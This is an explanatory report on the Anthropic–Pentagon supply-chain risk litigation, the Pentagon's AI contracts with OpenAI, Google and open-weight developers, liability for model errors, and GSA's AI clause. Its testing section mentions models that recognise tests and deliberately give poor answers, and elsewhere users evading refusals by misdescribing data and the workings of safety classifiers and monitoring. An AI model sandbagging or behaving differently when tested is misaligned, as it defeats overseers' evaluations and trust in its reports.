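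Lin concluded that the Pentagon's stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising the government in public, and had violated the company's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic and conceded that no statute authorised it.

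The government said in a court filing that, whatever its contractual rights, it feared Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivery to reflect the company's moral and policy judgments. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by accepting the "any lawful use" term. That made it hard for the government to argue that Anthropic's refusal of the term was the real reason for the designation.

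Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in September, joined by Judge Rao. They read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Neither definition requires a bad motive, so under these definitions a developer that trains its model to refuse a task manipulates the model in a way that denies the customer a function.

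Anthropic had acknowledged that it builds restrictions into Claude to block tasks it does not want the model to perform. Katsas therefore treated manipulation as a "certainty" and not just a risk, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". It held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

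The majority relied on Anthropic's training of each new version, so its reasoning does not depend on a kill switch. It said the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". It also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since dealt with those refusals, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

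The two bans that started the dispute do not fit this theory well, because they were only promises in a contract. At the hearing in May, Katsas himself asked why Anthropic could not build the weapons ban into the model. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that this was not currently possible, because Claude would need to know whether a human was involved in the decision, according to Courthouse News' *DC Circuit slams Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic as overreach*. The majority was therefore worried about what Anthropic might train into later versions. It held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that the company would stop Claude from doing national security work the department considered authorised and necessary, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

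The majority considered less intrusive measures but accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow inquiry into every use of Claude by each prime contractor. Anthropic said the designation had branded it a threat to national security. The court doubted that this harmed the company more than ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have, and noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had since passed $900 billion.

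The majority also excused the lack of advance notice. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March and considered its reply, and Hegseth confirmed the designation on 3 June. Anthropic then filed a second petition (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), which the court decided together with the first. The majority held that Anthropic could not show that an earlier chance to respond would have helped, since it had already made its case to the Secretary and failed.

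Katsas wrote that the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, because words such as "adversary" and "subvert" imply hostility. The courts therefore do not conflict over the statutes, but they do conflict over the facts behind the free speech claim. Lin cited Hegseth's attack on the company's "arrogance" and the complaints about press coverage in Michael's memorandum. The majority pointed out that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of public advocacy and broke with it only after it refused a contract term. Both accounts draw on real evidence, but the government's filing in California implies that signing would not have ended the Pentagon's distrust, which makes the majority's account harder to accept.

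### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic. She had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, and her dissent focused on the meaning of "manipulate" in section 4713.

The phrase "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list, after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Courts often read a general phrase in that position as covering only things similar to the earlier items. Henderson concluded, with support from the law's history, that the phrase reaches only intentionally subversive acts that a supplier carries out by deception. Anthropic had written its restrictions into its contracts and defended them openly. In her view, the statute was not meant to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes.

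The text gives some support to both sides. The majority's reading is favoured by the fact that Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one verb, and that "extract data" can describe something innocent. But if any deliberate control over how a product works counts as manipulation, the word "sabotage" adds almost nothing, and it is odd that Congress included it.

Henderson also warned that if Anthropic's replacement wanted any restriction on its product, it would have to give way to the Secretary or risk being designated a threat itself. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor is certain to manipulate its product if it is willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

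Her distinction between open and hidden restrictions helps show when testing matters. A buyer can find the restrictions written in its contract without testing, and can refuse the terms or buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon did. Testing is useful for finding undisclosed restrictions, which are what the government said it feared.

### The argument over testing

At the hearing, Dunbar tried to separate the government's two fears. He said the "headline-grabbing theory" that Anthropic could switch Claude off during operations in Iran was factually wrong. The other fear was that a future version might contain limits Secretary Hegseth could not detect. Dunbar argued that if Hegseth was not satisfied that his tests would find them, the less intrusive solution was to stop buying new versions.

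Sharon Swingle, for the Justice Department, answered that the Pentagon no longer trusted Anthropic and could not rule out that the company would build its red lines into a model "in a way that could be only known in practice". According to Lawfare, the government had made much the same case in California, warning that undisclosed guardrails reflecting the company's private morality could endanger troops and civilians.

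Dunbar was right that refusing an update protects the Pentagon from whatever is in it, but the disadvantage of keeping an old model grows as adversaries adopt newer ones. If the Pentagon distrusted every future version, refusing them all would amount to gradually dropping Anthropic as a supplier.

Ordinary non-renewal would still have been milder than a designation, because it would not have required every defense contractor to stop using Claude in Pentagon work. The government replied in the California case that its ordinary powers could not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor, whose model might be part of another company's product. That concern is fair, but Lin found no mention of it in Michael's memorandum, and she thought ordinary purchasing rules already had ways to handle risky subcontractors.

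The strength of the government's argument depends on the kind of limit. Suppose a new version of Claude Gov refuses one in 200 requests to rank possible targets. A general test of 1,000 prompts that includes 20 such requests would miss the problem about 90% of the time. A test of 600 such requests would catch it about 95% of the time. The Pentagon knew from the negotiations which subjects Anthropic objected to, so its testers could have written those 600 prompts.

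Swingle's point is stronger for limits that Anthropic had never mentioned, and the government did worry about new red lines. Testers can still look for such limits with fairly little work, by running 10,000 past analyst requests through the old and new versions and reading every case in which only the new one refused. Software can pick out most refusals, so a person might have only a few dozen answers to read. Anthropic could not run this comparison, because it never sees the requests. But the comparison would miss a refusal on a subject that no analyst had yet raised, such as a kind of operation the military had not tried before. In that case the Pentagon might learn of the limit only in practice, possibly at a dangerous moment.

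Neither test would work well on a model that recognises when it is being tested, as recent models often do, or on one that gives deliberately poor answers instead of refusing. But these problems affect every developer's models, and OpenAI, Google and xAI also decide in training what their models will refuse. If the Pentagon's tests cannot find hidden limits, replacing Anthropic leaves the department exposed to the same risk from its new suppliers. If they can, the department could have used them on Anthropic's updates.

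The remaining issue is trust. A supplier's stated objections to some of the buyer's work are a good reason for extra testing and perhaps for choosing another company, but a weaker reason to find that the supplier threatens national security. Lin thought that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or insisting on terms.

On the majority's reading of section 4713, however, the quality of the Pentagon's tests seems to matter very little, because training a refusal into a model counts as manipulation whether or not a test would reveal it. A developer therefore cannot remove the risk by disclosing the model's limits or helping the customer test for them.

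### What the rulings leave open on liability

Both courts decided whether the government could exclude a supplier. They did not have to decide who pays when a model causes harm, because nobody in either case claimed that Claude's answers had injured them.

Neither ruling would settle a negligence or product liability case, but litigants will probably quote both. Someone injured by a wrong coordinate could cite the D.C. Circuit to show that Anthropic determines how each version behaves. Anthropic could cite Lin to show that it could neither see nor correct the fault once the Pentagon was running the model. Both points can be true, and together they would suggest that a developer is responsible for its design and for warning the customer, but not for monitoring the deployed copy.

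The lawyers' positions on testing would also matter if the Pentagon brought a claim against Anthropic over a fault in a model. If the contract made acceptance final except for latent defects, the Pentagon would want to show that a reasonable test could not have found the fault, which is close to what Swingle said about hidden limits. Anthropic would want to show that a reasonable test would have found it, and it has already told two courts how thoroughly the Pentagon tests each version. An argument that helped Anthropic resist the designation could therefore also help it avoid paying for a fault that the tests missed.

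A June 2026 presidential memorandum required vendors to get government approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. This changes little on a disconnected network, but it matters more where a developer can still reach the model or supply updates through a cloud. If a developer found a fault and waited three weeks for permission to correct it, it could reasonably blame the government for harm during those weeks.

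### Contractors, trade groups and the Pentagon's supporters

The designation applies to other companies through a standard contract clause, FAR 52.204-30, which prohibits them from supplying or using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". The scope of that phrase is unclear. Lawyers writing in National Law Review ask whether it covers a contractor's accounting or personnel software if Claude runs inside it, and expect some companies to stop using Anthropic's products altogether to be safe. Contractors have also received requests to certify that they do not use these products.

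The damage had spread beyond defense work before Lin's first order. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, one Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the FDA. This was probably the change to Elsa. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's actions. Trade associations told Lin that their members had had contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and trade associations also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit (Industry Trade Associations, 2026).

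Lawyers have suggested other suppliers that the September ruling might cover. The National Law Review lawyers suggest a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying, since it could "deny" the government access, or a developer that can send out updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds a logistics contractor that refuses to send staff into a war zone without enough protection. CCIA, a trade group for computer and communications companies, says the court has turned a protection against foreign espionage into a "potentially coercive mechanism" for federal purchasing.

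All of these critics advise or represent contractors, and their examples are extreme cases under the definition. A Secretary would still have to find that exclusion was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure would be enough. But the D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's finding on less intrusive measures without requiring a detailed inquiry, so those conditions may not protect an unpopular supplier very well.

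Parnell, speaking for the Pentagon, said the ruling "completely validates" the department's position. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, arguing that a vendor able to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the institute, said a company cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

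Thayer's argument about who should decide is persuasive, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. However, the Pentagon could have kept that decision by buying from someone else, without designating anyone. If only accountable officials may decide how the military uses a model, it also becomes harder for them to blame the developer when a use it warned against goes wrong, which AFPI's supporters may not welcome.

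### The petition for rehearing

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the designation was retaliation for its speech about AI safety, and that the panel wrongly allowed the Pentagon to act without first hearing from the company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the petition repeats all of Anthropic's earlier arguments. Such petitions rarely succeed, but the firm thinks the dissent and the conflict with the California court improve the odds.

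In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not acted on the petition by then.

Until it does, the section 4713 designation stays in force despite Anthropic's win in California. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to keep treating it as an active requirement. Michael said in September that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to move the rest by the end of that month. If the full court agreed with Henderson, contractors could use Claude in Pentagon work again, but the Pentagon would not have to buy it.

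## Agreements with OpenAI, Google and open-weight developers

The companies that replaced Anthropic on the Pentagon's classified networks kept different amounts of control over their models. OpenAI says it runs the safeguards around its models itself. Google has reportedly agreed to adjust its safeguards when the government asks. Nvidia and Reflection AI, a start-up Nvidia backs, make open-weight models, which the Pentagon can hold and retrain without the developer's help.

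Most of the contract text is secret. OpenAI has published extracts of its contract. Press reports give a few of Google's terms, but the full contract is classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. No part of the agreements with Nvidia and Reflection appears to be public.

### The 2025 prototype contracts

OpenAI had held a prototype contract with the Pentagon since June 2025, and Google, Anthropic and xAI had held theirs since July. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, much of them heavily redacted, that the outlet sued the government to obtain. The contracts let the Pentagon share its benchmark datasets with the companies and brief them on missions and threats. In return, the companies would brief officials on how their models perform and forecast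 the risks of future models.

Sharing benchmarks helps a developer find faults in how its model performs on work the developer cannot observe. But a model trained on the questions may score well without doing the job any better, so the Pentagon would need to hold back some questions for its own evaluations.

The forecasts give a developer a dated record of its warnings, which would help if someone later accused it of hiding a danger. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, told The Intercept that such forecasts have offered little evidence and tend to stress risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She prefers independent assessors. Her objection seems strongest for everyday faults, since a developer gains little by volunteering that its model misreads tables. But outsiders rarely see a model long before its release, so the Pentagon probably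 needs both developers' forecasts and independent assessments.

### What OpenAI published

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks on 27 February 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. It published parts of the text the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The agreement lets the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI also lists three uses it rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

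To enforce these limits, OpenAI relies heavily on running the models only in the cloud, never on "edge" devices such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI operates the runtime safeguards, which it calls its safety stack, and can update the classifiers that look for forbidden uses. It says it has full discretion over the safety stack and will not supply models without safety training. Cleared OpenAI engineers help the government use the system, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". The published terms do not show whether those researchers can read individual requests.

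An amendment dated 27 February allows the engineers to deploy to combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. It has a section on "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, so the difference may mean little.

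The contract wording is narrower than OpenAI's summary of it. Under the published clause, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and Hegseth can change Pentagon policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen it.

The published text supports that reply only in part. It dates the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to January 2023, but only in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control mentions "Department policy" without a date, so OpenAI's reading is stronger on testing than on human control. If that reading is right, the contract would still require realistic tests of autonomous uses even if the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board waived the directive.

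The surveillance terms drew heavy criticism, and on 2 March OpenAI published additional wording. Under it, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the ban covers personal data bought from commercial sources. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, warns in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that, because of the word "intentionally", the ban may not cover surveillance that happens as a by-product of another task. Tillipman adds that the clause opens with "consistent with applicable laws", and the government is usually the first to interpret those laws.

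OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that the NSA and other defense intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. OpenAI published no clause to that effect, and The Intercept (2026) reported in March that outsiders could not tell whether the promise was binding.

None of the published extracts mentions a warranty, a liability cap or an indemnity. HigherGov, a database of federal awards, lists OpenAI's 2025 contract as an "other transaction", and the papers from the lawsuit suggest the classified deployment was an amendment to it. If so, the deployment falls outside the Contract Disputes Act, which gives ordinary contractors a fixed procedure for disputes with the government. OpenAI and the government would have only the remedies they negotiated, which are secret.

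### Anthropic's criticism and OpenAI's answer

Amodei attacked OpenAI's safeguards in an internal memo that leaked in early March, calling such measures "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. A model cannot determine whether a person will check its answer before anyone acts on it, whether the records it is analysing belong to Americans, or whether someone bought them from a data broker. Users can often get round a refusal just by misdescribing the data.

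Amodei later apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*). The apology did not address the technical argument.

OpenAI had already published its case against Anthropic's approach. It said other developers had reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies, which are only promises by the customer. It said its own limits were easier to enforce because it runs the filters, keeps the models in the cloud and has security-cleared staff available. It added that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device.

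Each company has a point. Suppose an analyst gives the model 5,000 location records that use code numbers for people and places, and asks which people attend the same meetings. The request looks the same whether those people live in Ohio or Yemen, so a classifier that reads only the request cannot apply the surveillance ban. A cleared OpenAI employee who knew where the records came from could apply it. Enforcing the ban therefore depends a good deal on what OpenAI's staff can see, which the redacted oversight section may or may not cover.

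The cloud limit is stronger, since a drone that loses its radio link cannot use a model in a data centre. But planning software could still send targets chosen by a cloud model to drones that have a link.

Some of this was still unsettled when OpenAI announced it. Connie LaRossa, OpenAI's US national security policy lead, said in early March that the two sides were still negotiating the safeguards and had three months to resolve technical questions. OpenAI does not appear to have published the outcome. In July it restated its three bans in a set of national security principles, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

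### Models tuned for the military

The Pentagon also wanted a special version of OpenAI's model with "minimal refusal rates", according to a contract document reported by Biddle (2026) in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. The phrase appears in P00003, an update to the 2025 contract. A separate document signed by both sides on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

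OpenAI says that it rejected the phrase, that the Pentagon removed it, and that the government released an early draft by mistake. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the released document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. The documents are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such a model, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI agreed to supply one.

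If OpenAI had accepted a written order for few refusals, it could have argued that the Pentagon chose that behaviour and should answer for it, which is the kind of argument Boyle sometimes allows. By rejecting the order, OpenAI kept control of refusals and probably responsibility for them. A specification of "minimal" refusals would also have been too vague to test.

Some tuned models are already in use. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that a military ChatGPT joined the tools approved for unclassified work on 31 August, after months of security testing. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the models on GenAI.mil as government-tuned, but officials did not say what the tuning had changed.

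Michael told reporters that users of Maven, Palantir's platform for targeting and planning, liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He had an interest in presenting the switch as a success, and neither preference nor speed shows that the answers are right. An anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes' work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, partly because staff could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to their email. Experience with the public product is therefore a poor guide to the restricted one.

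Michael also said it was a mistake to have depended on a single model, whoever made it, because the leading developer changes often. Having several suppliers makes it easier to drop a faulty model, but it also requires more testing, since each model fails in its own way. If a platform switches between three models, a report of a wrong answer is of little use unless the log shows which model gave it.

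### Google's classified agreement

Google's agreement, reported in late April, lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The details come from the technology news site The Information. 9to5Google reported that Google must "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request" and has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safeguards.

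PYMNTS quotes a clause under which the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human control. Contract drafters normally write "shall not" for a ban, and "should not" reads more like advice. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the clause "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" before resigning in June.

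The reported terms leave unclear who operates the filters. On its disconnected cloud, Google runs the generative models but makes the customer responsible for output produced with modified filters. If the classified contract follows that pattern, Google's employees would run the filters, while the Pentagon would decide how strict they are and be responsible for the output if it loosened them. The contract may differ, and any warranty or liability cap in it is secret.

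It is also unclear how much Google knows about the Pentagon's use of its models. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned in October, told the BBC that the company "seems to have limited visibility" into how the Pentagon deploys them, according to International Business Times UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Kirsch may not have known the classified terms, but his claim would be plausible even if Google operated the system, because staff can keep an installation running without reading what its users type. Google's response described its checks before signing, saying that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes its acceptable use policies, as Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reported.

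If Google cannot see its model's errors, users have to catch them, and users may not have time. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the BBC that operators facing hundreds of AI-selected targets could hardly review them properly. Two people splitting 300 targets over a ten-hour shift would have four minutes for each. The reporting does not show that Google's models select targets.

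Google can refuse to build a particular weapon, but it has no similar power over the uses of a general model it has already supplied. In February, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon drone-swarm contest after an internal ethics review, The Next Web reported.

### Open weights from Nvidia and Reflection

Nvidia and Reflection were among the eight companies whose AI the Pentagon cleared for classified networks on 1 May. Michael called open source "a new effort here at the department", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Some of the eight were still finalising their contracts, and the Pentagon did not say what it was paying, if anything. It said the deals covered "lawful operational use", as reported in MLex's *US DoD announces agreements with frontier AI companies for classified work* (2026).

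Nvidia's agreement centres on its Nemotron models, which are designed for agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that open models are better for safety and security because users can inspect them, according to TechSpot. Reading the weights does not reveal most faults, but the Pentagon can test the exact file it will use as often as it likes, study the model's internal activity, and keep the file unchanged for years. But an adversary can also download the same public model and practise attacks on it.

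Holding the weights also gives the Pentagon much of what it otherwise has to negotiate for. The Pentagon's 2025 guidance on intellectual property covers the rights it needs to maintain, repair and upgrade AI systems throughout their life, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*.

Even with open models, the Pentagon would still depend on its integrators. Toh and Mullins (2026) point out in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that taxpayers funded Maven's development but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military. An open model inside Maven would get its data and instructions through Palantir's software.

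Open licences usually give users broad rights and almost no recourse. The open model licence that Nvidia has used for many Nemotron releases supplies the model "as is", without warranties, and excludes Nvidia's liability for damages. It makes users responsible for the outputs and requires them to indemnify Nvidia against third-party claims. The Anti-Deficiency Act would probably prevent the Pentagon from agreeing to such an open-ended indemnity. The Pentagon's agreements with Nvidia and Reflection may replace the public terms, and an integrator could offer its own warranty on the finished system.

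### Who made a fine-tuned model

Suppose an integrator fine-tunes Nemotron on Army maintenance manuals. The model's output gives a mechanic too low a torque for the wheel nuts of an armoured vehicle, and a wheel comes off on a public road and hits a car. The car's driver wants to sue whoever made the model.

US product law generally holds a manufacturer responsible for defects that existed when the product left its control. A component supplier is not usually responsible for the finished product unless the component was defective or the supplier played a substantial part in integrating it. If a court treated the model as a product, the integrator would look like the manufacturer of the maintenance assistant, and Nvidia like a component supplier.

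The companies could trace the fault by running the original and fine-tuned models on the same questions. Suppose the original gets 60 of 2,000 questions about wheel nuts wrong, and the fine-tuned model gets 20 wrong, 15 of which the original also got wrong. Fine-tuning would then have removed 45 errors and added 5.

If the mechanic's question is one of the 5, the integrator introduced the error. If it is one of the 15, the error was in Nvidia's weights, but Nvidia did not offer the model as a guide to armoured vehicles, and the integrator should have tested it for that job. Either way, the integrator is in a weaker legal position than Nvidia, unless the Army specified the fine-tuning closely enough for the defense in Boyle to apply. The driver could download the original model but would need the Pentagon or the integrator to hand over the fine-tuned one.

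If Army staff did the fine-tuning, the Army would in effect be the maker, and the driver's claim would be harder to win than one against a company. In Laird v. Nelms (1972), a case about sonic boom damage from a military plane, the Supreme Court held that people cannot sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act without showing fault. The driver would have to prove that someone was careless in training, testing or using the model, not just that the model was defective. Courts might also treat the government's decisions about how to train it as protected policy judgments.

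### Access and interference

The wrong wheel-nut figure could reach a mechanic through any of the three arrangements, but different people could deal with it.

| | OpenAI | Google | Nvidia or Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who operates the safeguards | OpenAI | Not public, but Google must help adjust them on request | The Pentagon or its integrator |
| Who might notice the error | Mechanics, and OpenAI's engineers if they work with the unit | Mechanics, since Google's view appears limited | Mechanics or the integrator |
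| Who could correct the model | OpenAI, probably with Pentagon approval | Google, probably with Pentagon approval | The Pentagon or its integrator |
| Liability terms | Not public | Not public for the classified contract | Nvidia's public licence excludes liability, and the Pentagon's terms are not public |

Filters against misuse would not have caught the error, because the mechanic asked an innocent question. But an OpenAI engineer with access to the model who heard about the wheel could check whether other units had received the same figure, and the company could correct the model for all of them, while Nvidia might never hear of the error. Without access, a developer may not know whether its model was involved in a disaster. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren,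 he said he did not know.

The buyer also has reason to fear interference, because a filter can block lawful requests by mistake. Suppose military users send a million requests a day, of which 10 break OpenAI's rules. A classifier catches 9 of those and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the rest, or about 1,000 requests. If it blocks what it flags, about 1,000 lawful requests fail every day, some perhaps during fighting. If it only records them, staff with security clearance have to read about 1,009 requests to find the 9. At five minutes each, that takes 84 hours, a full day's work for 10 or 11 people, and users will have their answers long before anyone reviews the flags.

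The developer could set the classifier to flag fewer requests, but it would then miss more of the 10. The Pentagon could also run the classifier itself and share the flags with the developer. The developer could then learn from the errors but could not block anything, which would be weaker protection against a Pentagon that wanted to break the rules.

In February, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, which could not block anything on the Pentagon's classified networks, and signed with OpenAI, which says it can. Access alone does not seem to explain this choice. Fortune (2026) reported that the limits Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described to his staff were essentially the ones Anthropic wanted. Tillipman suggests that the crucial difference was who interprets the limits. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit bans that it could enforce, while OpenAI tied its limits to laws and policies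 that the government interprets.

OpenAI's position may not be secure. The D.C. Circuit later held that a developer that trains its model to refuse tasks is manipulating its product, whatever its motive. A filter that OpenAI runs and updates during operations seems to count as manipulation at least as clearly.

Access could also make the developer easier to sue, as monitoring did for the consultant in the Michigan case. If OpenAI's staff had logs showing the wrong figure and did nothing, an injured driver could use that against the company. Nvidia would have a much better excuse for doing nothing.

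### Policy made by contract

These agreements set many of the rules that one would expect laws to set. The limits on using OpenAI's models for surveillance differ from those on Google's, although the same analyst might use both. Tillipman calls this "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate for questions such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

A contract binds only those who signed it. If analysts improperly used ChatGPT to monitor an American, that person could invoke the Constitution but probably could not enforce the surveillance ban in OpenAI's contract. The parties can also change the terms in private. OpenAI's March changes came after a public backlash, not a formal review.

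Remedies tend to come too late. A contractor in a dispute with the government normally has to keep working and claim money afterwards. OpenAI says it could end the agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms, but by then the forbidden use would already have happened. A company may not be able to terminate at all. According to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, the administration was ready to use "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic ordered the military to stop using it.

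Tillipman thinks OpenAI's safeguards may offer the most meaningful protection, because software can block a use as it happens. But it is unclear which contract term would take precedence if the filters blocked something lawful. In a January memorandum, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. Altman told staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to accept the safeguards "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. If he is right, OpenAI can keep its safeguards only while its models are clearly better than those of a company without them.

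Each side's rights also depend on how an agency buys the model, as Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains. If an integrator holds the contract, its separate agreement with the developer may govern how soldiers use the model, and that agreement may not include a promise the Pentagon made to the developer.

There is still a case for using contracts. Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that governments can use purchasing to turn legal aims into technical requirements before anyone builds a system. That works well for testable requirements, such as a maximum error rate on wheel-nut figures, which Congress would struggle to set for each model. It works less well for surveillance, because the buyer is the party that needs restraining. Tech Policy Press similarly accepts technical limits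 as a backstop but argues that democratic institutions should make the decisions about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Toh and Mullins propose that the government rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee AI systems, starting with their training data. They accept that this would cost more at first. Having this ability would help officials find faults without relying on a vendor, but it would not restrain the officials themselves.

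Statutes could do that and would apply to every supplier, including one willing to drop its safeguards. Axios reported in April that Congress had stalled on military AI. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, but in late November Broadband Breakfast was still asking which uses OpenAI meant.

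## The proposed AI clause for civilian agencies

The Pentagon negotiated its AI terms with one company at a time, and most of those terms are secret. GSA, which buys mainly for civilian agencies, has instead written a single public clause for the language models it buys. The clause makes the contractor responsible to the agency for much of what the model's developer does, even if the contractor cannot see into the model. GSA put the clause into effect on 19 October 2026 through a class deviation, the method agencies used to adopt the rewritten purchasing rules, but it has not yet started the formal rulemaking.

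### Two drafts and a final text

GSA published the first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026, a week after the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic ran out. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". GSA meant to add it to its schedule, or catalogue, but postponed that step and gave companies more time to comment, according to Mondaq's *GSA Delays Rollout Of AI Procurement Terms And Conditions* (2026). On 17 June it published a second draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and took comments until 3 August.

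GSA issued the final text on 28 September. It stays in force until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation, which would involve another round of public comment, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to bring it into the schedule on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Suppliers have little room to bargain over such updates. They normally get 60 days to accept, and GSA can decline to extend the contracts of those that refuse, according to National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026), published after the first draft.

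GSA narrowed the clause in most respects as it revised it. The comparison below draws on the March text, FedScoop, Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any for AI capabilities | Any in which a language model processes government data | Those for a system in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
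| Suppliers beneath the contractor | Contractor is responsible for all of them | Separate duties for four roles, including developer and integrator | Contractor must pass duties to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Foreign AI components | Banned | No ban | Preference for US systems, and disclosure of changes made for foreign governments |
| Cost of removing a model | Reasonable costs | A cap, after notice and a chance to fix the fault | A cap of 25% of the affected order |

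The final clause normally excludes tools that a contractor uses only internally, such as a chatbot that a consultant uses to draft a report. It would apply to a company that sells the agency a chatbot.

### Answering for the developer

The March draft made the contractor responsible for every "service provider", meaning any company that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the AI system in its product. A reseller whose chatbot used a developer's model through a cloud company would have been responsible for both the developer and the cloud company, even if it had a contract only with the cloud company.

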